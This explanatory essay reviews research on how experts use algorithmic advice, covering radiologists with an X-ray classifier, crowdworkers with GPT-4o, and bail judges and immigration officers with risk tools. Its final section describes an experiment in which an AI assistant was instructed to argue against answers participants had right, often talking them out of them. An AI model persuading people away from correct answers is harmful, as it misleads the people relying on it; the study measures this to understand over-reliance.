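| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's evidence looks no stronger than it is | 25.1% | 9.5 points lower |
| AI's evidence looks too strong | 52.4% | 3.2 points higher |
| AI's evidence points the wrong way | 22.5% | 4.2 points higher |

Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to an increase of about 0.2 points, which explains why the average is flat. The fitted model predicts the right direction in every row but much smaller changes, including an improvement of only 1.8 points in the first row. It seems to explain which cases go wrong much better than how badly they do.

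Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether fear of lawsuits might explain the results, since it could make radiologists willing to raise a probability but not to lower it. This explanation doesn't fit the results, because the radiologists did lower their probabilities when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

The evidence for double counting looks firmer than the evidence for automation neglect. The weights of 0.26 and 0.88 were estimated using the radiologists' unassisted probabilities as reported. When Agarwal and colleagues first adjusted those probabilities to match how often the finding was present, the weights were 0.60 and 0.64, so most of the neglect disappeared. The model with double counting still fitted better than the others, although all of them fitted much worse than before.

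This complicates the case for high trust. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more would presumably raise *b*, so they would gain more from predictions that added new information. But if they still ignored the overlap, the radiologist in the example would move from 59 percent towards 80. To rely on the system correctly, a radiologist has to judge both how accurate it is and how much of its evidence is new.

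### Who should read which X-ray

If radiologists can't combine the evidence well, a hospital could divide the cases instead. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best division for airspace opacity, using the AI's prediction to send each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI. The aim was to make

*mL* + *C*

as small as possible, where *L* is the expected harm from wrong decisions, counted in missed diagnoses, *m* is the cost of one missed diagnosis in dollars, and *C* is the cost of the radiologist's time. They set *C* at $10 for a radiologist, with or without the AI, because the AI did not make reading faster. For the AI alone it was zero. They estimated from the radiologists' own treatment decisions that a typical radiologist treats a false alarm as about half as bad as a miss.

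If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As the cost rises, more cases should go to radiologists, but even when a miss is extremely expensive, they should be involved in only 51 percent of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. The AI should decide alone where it is confident, because radiologists who see a confident prediction do worse than the prediction itself. Where it is uncertain, radiologists do better without seeing its prediction. The division of cases that minimises errors also saves about $4.90 of the $10 reading cost, compared with having radiologists read everything unaided.

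If radiologists combined the evidence correctly and each miss cost $10,000, it would be best for the AI to decide 21 percent of cases alone, because a radiologist would reach the same decision in those cases. Radiologists who could see the AI's prediction would decide the rest. So the conclusion that people and AI should work separately depends on mistakes that training might reduce.

The savings are also less certain than they look. The calculation treats one finding at a time, but a radiologist who has to open the X-ray anyway to look for a collapsed lung saves little time by leaving airspace opacity to the AI. Radiologists might also read cases differently if they knew they were getting only the ones that were difficult for the AI, which would be a problem for any proposal to let a system decide some cases alone.

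### Which radiologists benefited

About 48 percent of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI. If a hospital could identify them in advance, it could give the predictions only to them.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for ways to predict which radiologists benefited from AI, using 140 radiologists from the same experiment and all 15 findings for which the AI made predictions. Neither years of experience, nor specialising in chest radiology, nor having used AI tools before reliably predicted who benefited. The sample was varied enough for such relationships to show up. Nature Portfolio's *Reporting Summary* (2024) records that the 136 who answered the survey had between 1 and 45 years of experience, that 35 of them specialised in chest radiology and that 73 had used AI tools.

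The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment resisted the AI's wrong suggestions better than beginners did, but experienced radiologists may also benefit less from correct ones.

Skill didn't reliably predict how much radiologists benefited from AI either. Yu and colleagues found a strong relationship between low skill and improvement, but it was no longer statistically significant when they measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another. Everyone does unusually badly on some cases by chance, and will probably do better on a second reading of those cases with or without help. Weak readers will therefore seem to gain the most if researchers use the same unassisted readings to measure both skill and improvement.

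The size of the AI's error mattered more. Radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points when the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the specialists' average, but rose by 16.8 points when the prediction was off by more than 80. Such large AI errors were rare (371 readings, compared with about 176,000 in the accurate group), but they misled radiologists much as planted errors do. Predictions that were too high also reduced accuracy more than predictions that were too low by the same amount.

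A newer analysis of all 227 radiologists, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), partly revises the finding about skill. It measured how accurate each radiologist was without help and how closely their average confidence matched that accuracy. Less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI than others whose confidence matched their accuracy about as closely. At the same level of accuracy, radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

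The differences are small. A radiologist one standard deviation better at judging their own accuracy gained about half a percentage point more, which is roughly the average improvement in this analysis (from 90.1 to 90.6 percent correct across the 15 findings). The result for confidence was also no longer statistically significant when Martin used other measures of calibration. It still makes sense, because deciding whether to defer to a machine requires some idea of how likely you are to be wrong.

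### Which predictions to show

Hiding uncertain predictions seemed to help radiologists. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied when this is a good idea more generally. They asked people on the survey platform Prolific to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, a task that needs no medical training. The AI was GPT-4o, with its probabilities adjusted so that, for example, 70 percent of the statements it rated 70 percent likely to be true were true.

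In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements after seeing the AI's probability for each one. The researchers used these judgments to plot a curve, *V*(*x*), of how often people were right when the AI's probability was *x*. If people had copied the AI, their share of correct answers would have been *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. They did worse than that when *x* was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and better in between. When *x* was 0.5, the AI was no better than a coin toss, but people were right 62 percent of the time.

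The shape of the curve also shows whether to hide differences between predictions, for example by telling people "50 percent" when the prediction is either 40 or 60 percent. If the curve sags in the middle, people are right less often at 50 than on average at 40 and 60, so they do better with the exact numbers. The curve did sag, so people should see every prediction on the cases they decide. The researchers used the curve to predict how accurate different arrangements would be.

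| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three AI ratings | 73.2% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's exact probability | 73.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without it | 74.8% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% |

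A second experiment tested all of these except leaving every case to the AI, and the results came within 1.6 points of the predictions. Dividing the cases between people and the AI helped more than having both work on the same cases. Once the AI had taken the cases it was confident about, showing people its probabilities for the rest was predicted to add 0.3 points, but the effect in the second experiment was indistinguishable from zero.

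So uncertain predictions harmed the radiologists' performance but not the fact-checkers'. The difference may come from how much evidence the humans and the AI shared. The radiologists and CheXpert used the same image. The fact-checkers said they had used outside sources for 64 percent of statements, while GPT-4o had no internet access, and the correlation between their unaided judgements and the AI's was only 0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones. With so little shared evidence, the fact-checkers had little to count twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) builds a general theory on this idea, in which the AI's ability and its overlap with human knowledge together determine whether advice improves or worsens decisions.

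The fact-checkers also gave the AI too little influence. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that people responded to the AI's probabilities about as strongly as they should have but put too much weight on their own evidence. Of the statements that people rated as certainly false, 29 percent were true. If experts make the same mistake, telling them how accurate the system is will not help much, because they misjudge their own accuracy rather than the system's.

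### An old classifier, a disputed standard and a short training

CheXpert dates from 2019 and gives only probabilities, without marking the location of a problem on the X-ray. A better system would presumably be worth following more often. The fact-checking study estimates that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best arrangement would still leave people a substantial though much smaller share of the statements, but would do barely better than leaving everything to the AI. Those people were amateurs, who without help scored only about two points more than they would have by answering "true" every time, so radiologists might remain useful for longer. Radiologists' clearest advantage over CheXpert was access to the clinical history. A newer system that also used the history would reduce that advantage and share more evidence with the radiologist, which could lead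 to more double counting.

The claim that the AI beat 78 percent of radiologists depends heavily on using the five specialists' judgement as the reference. When Agarwal and colleagues instead used the average judgement of the other radiologists in the experiment, the AI beat only 43 to 48 percent of them, depending on whether those radiologists had seen the clinical history. By this standard, the AI's predictions still didn't help and made radiologists slightly less accurate, though a standard built from unassisted readings naturally favours people who read without assistance. When the researchers used the specialists' average probability directly, without rounding it to yes or no, the predictions improved accuracy by 0.6 points. The average effect was close to zero under every standard, but it was positive under some and negative under others.

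The radiologists also had little time to get to know the AI. They read about its accuracy, saw 50 example X-rays with its predictions, and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting. About 60 percent had used other AI tools for radiology. Practice might have taught them when to follow this one, but the 33 radiologists in Vietnam, who read with the AI in four sessions over at least six weeks, showed little sign of learning this. The AI's effect on their accuracy was no better in the last session than in the first, within the margin of error. The fact-checkers gave the AI too little weight even though they saw the right answer after every statement.

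Years of using an AI tool may do more to increase radiologists' trust in its accurate predictions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an approved AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the embolisms it flagged at first, but only 12 percent by the second year.

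The radiologists may have learned that the tool was usually right. But each radiologist's monthly number of scans nearly doubled over the same period, which would have left them less time to disagree with it. Patient mortality also did not change. The follow-up scans are inconclusive too. After radiologists had diagnosed an embolism that the AI had not flagged, 54 percent of the scans over the next 30 days showed no embolism, according to both the radiologist and the AI. Either the original diagnosis was wrong, or the clot had gone by then.

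## Bail judges who overrule risk scores

Researchers could score the radiologists because specialists could look at the same X-rays and say what was there. It is hard to tell whether a judge was right to overrule a risk score, because when a judge keeps someone in jail until trial, nobody learns what that person would have done if released.

### The decision and the score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person can go home to await trial and on what conditions. No court has yet found the person guilty, so judges should avoid jail unless release is risky. The main risks are that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime before the case ends. If the risks seem low, the judge can release the person on a signed promise to return, which Dane County, Wisconsin, calls a signature bond. Otherwise the judge can demand cash, and people who can't pay usually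 stay in jail.

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. The man couldn't pay it and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. People can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and they are more likely to plead guilty while they are held there.

More than 40 American jurisdictions have given their judges a risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. The tool uses nine factors covering the person's age and criminal history, such as past convictions and missed court dates, but not race or gender. Each factor adds a whole number of points, which the developers set using a statistical analysis of 750,000 cases. The points produce a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another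 from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a violent crime. A separate formula turns these results into a recommendation, such as a signature bond or cash bail. That formula also reflects local conditions, including how much risk the jurisdiction will accept, so the same scores can lead to different recommendations in different places.

The predictions are useful but rough. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, cites an analysis of six pretrial tools, including this one. If one person will get into trouble and another won't, such tools give the first person the higher score between 64 and 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

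### The outcomes nobody sees

To know whether overriding a system helps, we need to know how often the overrides are right. A bail court can learn this only for lenient overrides. If the judge releases someone for whom the tool recommended cash bail, the court finds out whether they return, but if the judge jails someone the tool recommended releasing, it can't find out whether they would have returned. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

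The behavior of released people may be a poor guide to how jailed people with the same score would have behaved. Suppose 100 people have the same score, the judge jails 20 of them, and police rearrest 8 of the other 80, or 10 percent. That rate is about right for the jailed people if the judge picked them for some irrelevant reason, but their risk was probably well above 10 percent if the judge picked them because they had threatened witnesses. The court's records may look the same in both cases.

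Avoiding assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released doesn't tell us much either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tried to estimate the share of judges in one city who did worse than an algorithm. They supposed first that every jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble, and then that none would have, which left a possible range of 0 to 98 percent.

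### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial can avoid part of the problem. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed one from Dane County in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Staff gave the judge a printout of the Public Safety Assessment if the case number was even and withheld it if the number was odd. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record.

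The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues present it as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final result. They don't report how many judges took part. They refer to "the same human judge" deciding with and without the tool, but the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* attributes the decisions to more than one court commissioner. Either way, the results can't show whether some judges used the tool better than others.

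The breakdown below is from the 2024 version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and judge both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Tool and judge both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Tool chose cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool chose a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

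The judge disagreed with the tool in 30.1 percent of cases without seeing its recommendation and in 24.5 percent after seeing it. The first figure shows how often the two would have differed anyway, so it isn't really an override rate. Seeing the recommendation removed a little under a fifth of the disagreements but barely changed how often the judge demanded cash bail, which was about 25 percent of the time in both groups.

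The recommendation may have mattered mostly in close cases. PBS Wisconsin reported on a hearing in the county for a man with three pending cases. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail, and the defence wanted a signature bond. The official in charge called it "a close call" and followed the assessment.

Ben-Michael and colleagues considered two kinds of error. A judge can give a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime, or demand cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The court can see only the first kind, but randomisation makes it possible to measure how much the tool changed the frequency of the second. The even-numbered and odd-numbered cases should include the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of these people gets either a signature bond or a needless demand for cash, so if more of them get signature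 bonds when the judge has the tool, needless cash bail must have fallen by the same amount.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports slightly earlier data from the trial that illustrate this. Without the tool, 494 of 943 people (52.4 percent) got a signature bond and committed no new crime that the researchers knew of. With the tool, 503 of 948 did (53.1 percent), so needless cash bail was about 0.7 percentage points less common. Signature bonds followed by a new crime fell from 22.4 to 21.3 percent. The two errors combined fell by 1.7 points, which could easily be chance. The 2025 analysis also found no significant change in either kind of error or in the total.

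The trial could have missed a modest benefit. Those counts imply a margin of error of about 7 points, before any statistical adjustment. Seeing the recommendation led the judge to agree with the tool in only an additional 5.6 percent of cases. If no other decisions changed, errors would have fallen by 5.6 points if the tool was right in all of those cases, and by about 1 point if it was right in 60 percent of them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the trial reasonably powered and conclude that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. Their conclusion seems right, but the trial was too small to show that the tool didn't help at all.

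No group of cases had the tool deciding alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. It would have demanded cash needlessly much more often than the judge, without clearly preventing more new crimes. It recommended cash in about 36 percent of cases, so this is not surprising. Whether its total error rate would have been higher was unclear overall, though it was significantly higher for non-white arrestees. The judge was clearly better if a needless demand for cash is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime by someone released. If it is less bad than that, the comparison was inconclusive, and no weighting made the tool clearly better. (Llama 3, an open language model that is now old, was also harsher than the judge when given the same information.)

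### What 62 judges did with their discretion

A 2025 paper by Angelova and colleagues in the *Review of Economic Studies* is much less favorable to judges. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city had developed its own tool, which also scored people from 1 to 6 for each of the two main risks and recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for new crime. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. They overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release, 54 percent of the recommendations to detain, and 18 percent of all recommendations.

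A judge might override the tool because they want to release more people than its designers did, or because they disagree with its assessment of who is risky. Only the disagreement about risk tests how well the judge predicts. Angelova and colleagues isolated this disagreement in three steps.

First, they compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, the benchmark was the misconduct rate (missed court dates or new arrests) that would have resulted from releasing the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores.

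Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so the second step was to estimate what they would have done if released. The court's rota assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar people. Suppose judges who release 80 percent of low-scoring defendants see misconduct from 14 percent of those they release, and judges who release 90 percent see it from 15 percent. Extending that trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 16 percent for the whole group. Repeating this for different score cut-offs produced a benchmark for every judge.

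Finally, they estimated how many judges did better or worse than their benchmarks, after allowing for luck.

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher on average than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent, or about six people, did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges made overrides no better than random.

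The better judges were no more lenient than the others and had similar politics and experience. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, the one notable difference in their backgrounds. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper.

The better judges seem to have differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. To test this, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict the judges' decisions using only the information the algorithm used. Such a model copies the judges' habits but leaves out anything else they noticed. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so the additional information apparently helped them, while the weaker judges did worse than the model of theirs.

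The weaker judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which are a poor guide to risk, and too little to aggravating factors in the report, such as a threat to the victim. They also overreacted to dramatic cases. After hearing a case in which police had arrested a released defendant for a serious violent crime, they jailed many more low-risk people, but misconduct among those they released did not detectably fall. In a survey, they put far more importance than the better judges did on demographic factors such as race, and less on mental health, substance abuse and whether the person could afford bail.

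Like Adam Hart with the sepsis alert, these judges had information that their algorithm lacked, but most of them made worse decisions as a result. So experts need extra information to override an algorithm well, but having it is far from enough.

Some of the judges may have had aims other than preventing misconduct, although the city's law allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted missed court dates and new crimes separately. A judge with another aim would still have done worse at the job the law prescribes, but not necessarily because of bad predictions.

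### The same scores with a new recommendation

Judges in Kentucky became more willing to release people when the state added a recommendation to the risk scores they already received. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines about 131,000 bail decisions there from 2011 to 2013. The state's tool scored each defendant from 0 to 24 points based on 12 questions. A pretrial officer then told the judge over the phone whether the risk was low (up to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), and the judge decided within minutes.

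In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It gave no recommendation for people at high risk and didn't change how the tool worked. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright compared people on either side of the line between scores of 13 and 14. Before the law, being just below the line already raised the chance of release without money bail by 6.5 percentage points, because the judge heard "moderate" instead of "high". After the law, it raised the chance by 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is large compared with the 16 percent of people scoring 14 who were getting lenient decisions.

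Part of that difference may come from the risk levels themselves, because the law also required judges to consider them. Albright estimates that judges had already been using them in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the other 20 percent, the effect of the recommendation is 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, so it made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in these borderline cases. The recommendation also had an effect where judges could hardly have learned anything from the risk level. Among people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, lenient decisions rose from 66 percent to about 81 percent.

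If recommendations worked only by informing judges about risk, this one should have done very little. Albright's explanation is that it made mistakes less costly to the judge. When someone commits a crime after release, the public can see the mistake and blame the judge. When a judge needlessly jails someone, nobody can prove it was a mistake. In simplified form, the judge in Albright's model demands cash when

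*rB* > *jD*,

where *r* is the chance of misconduct after release without money bail, *B* is the blame the judge would get for it, *j* is the chance that demanding cash leads to jail, and *D* is what jailing someone costs the judge. Suppose *r* is 0.2, *B* is 6, *j* is 0.5 and *D* is 2. Then *rB* is 1.2 and *jD* is 1, so the judge demands cash. If an official recommendation to release reduces *B* to 4, *rB* falls to 0.8 and the judge releases the person, even though the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

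As Albright told McKay, the legislature may now take some of the blame for a lenient choice. The results fit this explanation, but Albright didn't measure blame directly. Judges may also have felt that they ought to do what the legislature wanted, or found it easier not to give a reason for an override. Under any of these explanations, they relied on the tool more without having new grounds to trust it. The increase in leniency shows that their decisions moved in the direction the state wanted, but not that the decisions got better.

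### When the software stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made a change in the opposite direction to the risk tool its officers use to help decide whom to detain. The tool could originally recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. In June 2017, ICE removed the option to recommend release.

Hausman found in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (2025) that releases fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. Officers followed the tool's detention recommendations only slightly less often than before. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who overrode the tool to release someone.

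The officers may have been doing what they understood their employer wanted, even though this looks like extreme over-reliance. Unlike judges, they answer to supervisors. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020), a working paper on the same agency, presents evidence that officers began departing from the tool's release recommendations in February 2017, four months before the software changed. The new software may therefore have partly formalised a policy that officers were already carrying out. Albright adds that the tool's predictions changed at the same time as its recommendations, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two changes.

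Officers still rarely override the tool to release people. An inspector general found that they released about 3 percent of the 339,478 people the tool recommended detaining in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. By comparison, the judges in Angelova's city overrode 54 percent of their tool's recommendations to detain.

### Why the results can all hold

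Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a tool that predicts well may not predict better than judges, and that even one that does may not improve their decisions. Only the Dane County trial compared cases with and without a tool to test whether it improves decisions. Every judge in Angelova's study had the algorithm, so the study can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether a tool alone would outperform a judge. One reason may be that Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's recommendations unchanged, while Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's threshold to match each judge's release rate. A tool can rank people by risk better than a judge and still recommend unnecessary cash bail more often, if its designers set a strict threshold.

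Here is an invented example with 100 people, 25 of whom would commit a new crime if released without cash bail.

| | Demands for cash | Needless demands | New crimes by people released | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Tool with its own threshold | 36 | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| Tool with the judge's threshold | 25 | 14 | 14 | 28 |

A study would slightly favour the judge if it used the tool's own threshold, and would favour the tool if it used the judge's. There is no evidence that this happened in Dane County, where the tool may also have ranked defendants less accurately than the mid-Atlantic city's algorithm did. That city built its algorithm for its own defendants and tested it on them, whereas Dane County used a tool designed for the whole country.

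Results can vary even with the same tool. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted the Public Safety Assessment in 2014 along with other reforms. MDRC found that the county then released more people without an increase in missed court dates or new charges. The other reforms may account for much of this result.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. In Virginia, the influence of one sentencing tool declined over time. But their review doesn't cover the Kentucky or immigration studies, which found much larger effects. In both cases, a legislature or the officers' own superiors backed the recommendation. How often people follow a tool seems to depend partly on who wants them to, so a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that they trust it.

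A judge who often overrides the algorithm can still rely on it too much, by rejecting good recommendations and accepting bad ones. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that most of the 62 judges would have done better to override the algorithm less. But a rule requiring fewer overrides would also have stopped the best six or so judges from improving on it. The court couldn't reliably have exempted those judges, because even with 37,855 cases, the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them.

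## Telling users to be sceptical, and showing them errors

Most of the judges in the city Angelova studied overrode their algorithm too readily, but many of the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment accepted wrong suggestions. A simple response to the second problem is to warn experts that the advice may be wrong, as notices on AI chatbots already do. A hospital could give its staff the same warning about a diagnostic tool, or show them some of the tool's mistakes before they start using it. There are good arguments for encouraging distrust in this way, but the experiments on it have mostly been disappointing.

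### Trusting a tool while watching it

Users can trust and distrust a system at the same time if trust and distrust are separate attitudes, as the management researchers Lewicki, McAllister and Bies proposed in 1998. Peters and Visser base their case for distrust on this account. They explain that low trust is only a lack of hope and confidence, whereas high distrust means active suspicion and vigilance. Someone with high trust and high distrust pursues the benefits of a relationship and keeps checking for the risks. A doctor with both attitudes might use a diagnostic program every day and still look up every drug dose it gives.

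Trust and distrust are more commonly seen as two ends of one scale. On that view, making users more suspicious makes them less willing to rely on the system. Peters and Visser point out that this reduces reliance on good advice as well as bad. Users need to stop relying on a system if, and only if, it is wrong, and vigilance might help them do that. Some psychological research makes this plausible. In experiments by Posten and Gino, for example, distrustful people remembered more, and trusting people accepted more misinformation.

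Peters and Visser admit that there is little evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. The most widely used questionnaire on trust in automation has 12 statements, 5 of them about distrust. Researchers often reverse the scores for those 5 and add up all 12, which assumes that trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single scale. But when Spain and colleagues analysed people's answers, the two sets of statements seemed to measure related but different things.

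In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) give a reason for distrust that has little to do with error rates. A health insurer might use a program to estimate people's risk of future illness and raise their premiums accordingly. Even if independent agencies have certified the program, customers have reason to distrust it, because the insurer makes more money when the estimates are too high. That reason holds even if the insurer never overcharges anyone. Paaßen and colleagues call this justified caution healthy distrust. They add that people can trust a system on the tasks it was trained for and distrust it on others.

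### An instruction to stay sceptical

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested whether telling people to be sceptical helps. Peters and Visser had argued for distrust, and Scharlau is one of Paaßen's co-authors, so Peters and Scharlau both had reason to hope that it would.

Researchers ran four experiments, with 61 students in a laboratory and 70 people online. Some participants sorted geometric shapes into two types, using rules they had to work out from examples. Others judged whether pictures of faces and everyday objects were real or AI-generated. Everyone did the task alone in one session and with advice in another. The participants thought the advice came from an AI, but the researchers had generated it. It was right about 90 percent of the time for the first 72 cases. Over the next 72, its accuracy fell to 75, then 60, then 45 percent, and for the last 72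 it returned to 90 percent.

All participants read that the AI was very good at the task but could make errors. Half also read that some errors might be obvious to a human, that intuition was a useful guide to the rest, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

Peters and Scharlau measured performance with a standard score from signal detection theory,

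*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

For the pictures, *H* could be the share of fakes that a person calls fake, and *F* the share of real pictures that the person calls fake. The function *z* turns each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who guesses scores 0. Someone who scores 2 and doesn't favour either answer is right about 84 percent of the time.

Advice raised the average score by 0.89 in the neutral group and 0.85 in the sceptical group. The difference amounts to less than one percentage point of accuracy and could easily be chance. When the advice was right, the sceptical group gained about 0.13 less from it, a statistically clear difference. When the advice was wrong, they seemed to lose about 0.07 less, but this could be chance. The evidence that the instruction reduced the benefit of good advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that it protected people from bad advice.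 The results favoured the sceptical instruction in only one of the four experiments, and Peters and Scharlau found no pattern that would explain why.

When the advice got worse, participants' trust fell and their distrust rose, but only after accuracy had dropped below 75 percent. (The paper's abstract gives the opposite directions, but its results section is clear.) When the advice improved, performance recovered but neither rating did, so people apparently used the advice as much as before while trusting it less.

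These results offer little support for the two-attitude account. People who reported more trust reported less distrust, as they would if the two were ends of one scale. But the experiments used only one question for each attitude, and participants may have answered the second by reversing their answer to the first. People with more distrust lost less from wrong advice but also gained less from right advice. A general reluctance to follow advice would explain both effects, whereas vigilance should have reduced the losses without reducing the gains.

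None of the participants were experts in the task, and Peters and Scharlau suggest that people may need expertise to benefit from distrust. Following intuition may also have been bad advice for some of the pictures, because people in an experiment they cite systematically mistook AI-generated faces for real ones. Participants also read the instruction only at the start. Peters and Scharlau mention another study in which a disclaimer that stayed visible throughout did reduce over-reliance.

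### Why a general warning costs good advice

A warning that covers every recommendation doesn't identify the wrong ones. It can still help if it makes people check the recommendations and they can then see which to reject.

Take only the cases where the expert and the system disagree, and let *q* be the share in which the expert is right. Suppose a warning makes the expert reject an extra share *b* of the wrong advice and an extra share *a* of the right advice. The change in correct answers per disagreement is

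*qb* − (1 − *q*)*a*,

which is positive only if *b*/*a* is greater than (1 − *q*)/*q*. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the expert was right in 10 of the 30 disagreements, so *q* is one third and *b* has to be more than twice *a*. If the warning saves 3 of the 10 cases where the advice is wrong (*b* = 0.3) but loses 3 of the 20 where it is right (*a* = 0.15), it achieves nothing.

The better the system, the more selective the warning has to make people. If the expert were right in only one disagreement in ten, *b* would have to be more than nine times *a*. A warning attached to one doubtful recommendation can meet this requirement more easily, because it identifies the case to check.

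### Practice on the system's mistakes

Showing people an AI's mistakes might teach them to recognise bad advice. He, Bharos and Gadiraju tested this in *To Err Is AI!* (2024) with 234 crowdworkers, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed there. An AI gave its verdict and highlighted the words that had influenced it most. It was right in 8 cases out of 10.

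Between two sets of 10 reviews, three-quarters of the participants did a "debugging" exercise on 8 more reviews. They said whether the AI was right, corrected its highlighting where they thought it was misleading, and then saw the right answers. The other participants judged the same 8 reviews in the usual way, without feedback.

After the exercise, accuracy fell from 67 to 63 percent, which He and colleagues report as a significant drop. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer, the participant switched to the AI's answer 28 percent of the time, down from 34. When the AI was wrong, participants kept 61 percent of their own right answers, down from 64, whereas they would have kept more if they had become more selective. The share of wrong answers that they corrected by following the AI also fell, from 38 to 30 percent. The last three changes were not statistically significant,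 but none of them suggests better judgement.

One likely reason is that the exercise made the AI look less accurate than it was. The AI was right 80 percent of the time, but He and colleagues deliberately made it wrong in half of the 8 practice cases, to encourage a critical attitude and avoid revealing its true accuracy. That made its answers to yes-or-no questions no better than a coin toss, so anyone who learned from the exercise would sensibly have relied on it less, and then done worse. Participants already underrated the AI before the exercise, guessing that it had been right in about 6 cases out of 10.

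People who saw the AI's mistakes first showed the largest drop in switching, from 39 to 29 percent. He and colleagues warn that such training can leave a bad first impression. But the changes did not differ significantly between the groups, including the one that skipped the exercise. Participants spent an average of 51 minutes on the study, so tiredness may explain some of the decline.

To avoid this problem, a hospital could show staff a representative sample of cases, but staff would then see few errors and might not learn to recognise them. It could instead show many errors and tell staff plainly how rare errors are in practice, but He and colleagues didn't test that.

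### Being told the right answer

People adjust much better when they learn after each case whether the advice was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer science, logic and probability questions, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to that size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. In one experiment, with 420 students, the assistant argued for the right answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against an answer that the participant had got right and felt sure about.

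Half the students saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often the assistant talked students out of a correct answer in the fifth conversation.

| | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see them | 38% | 48% |

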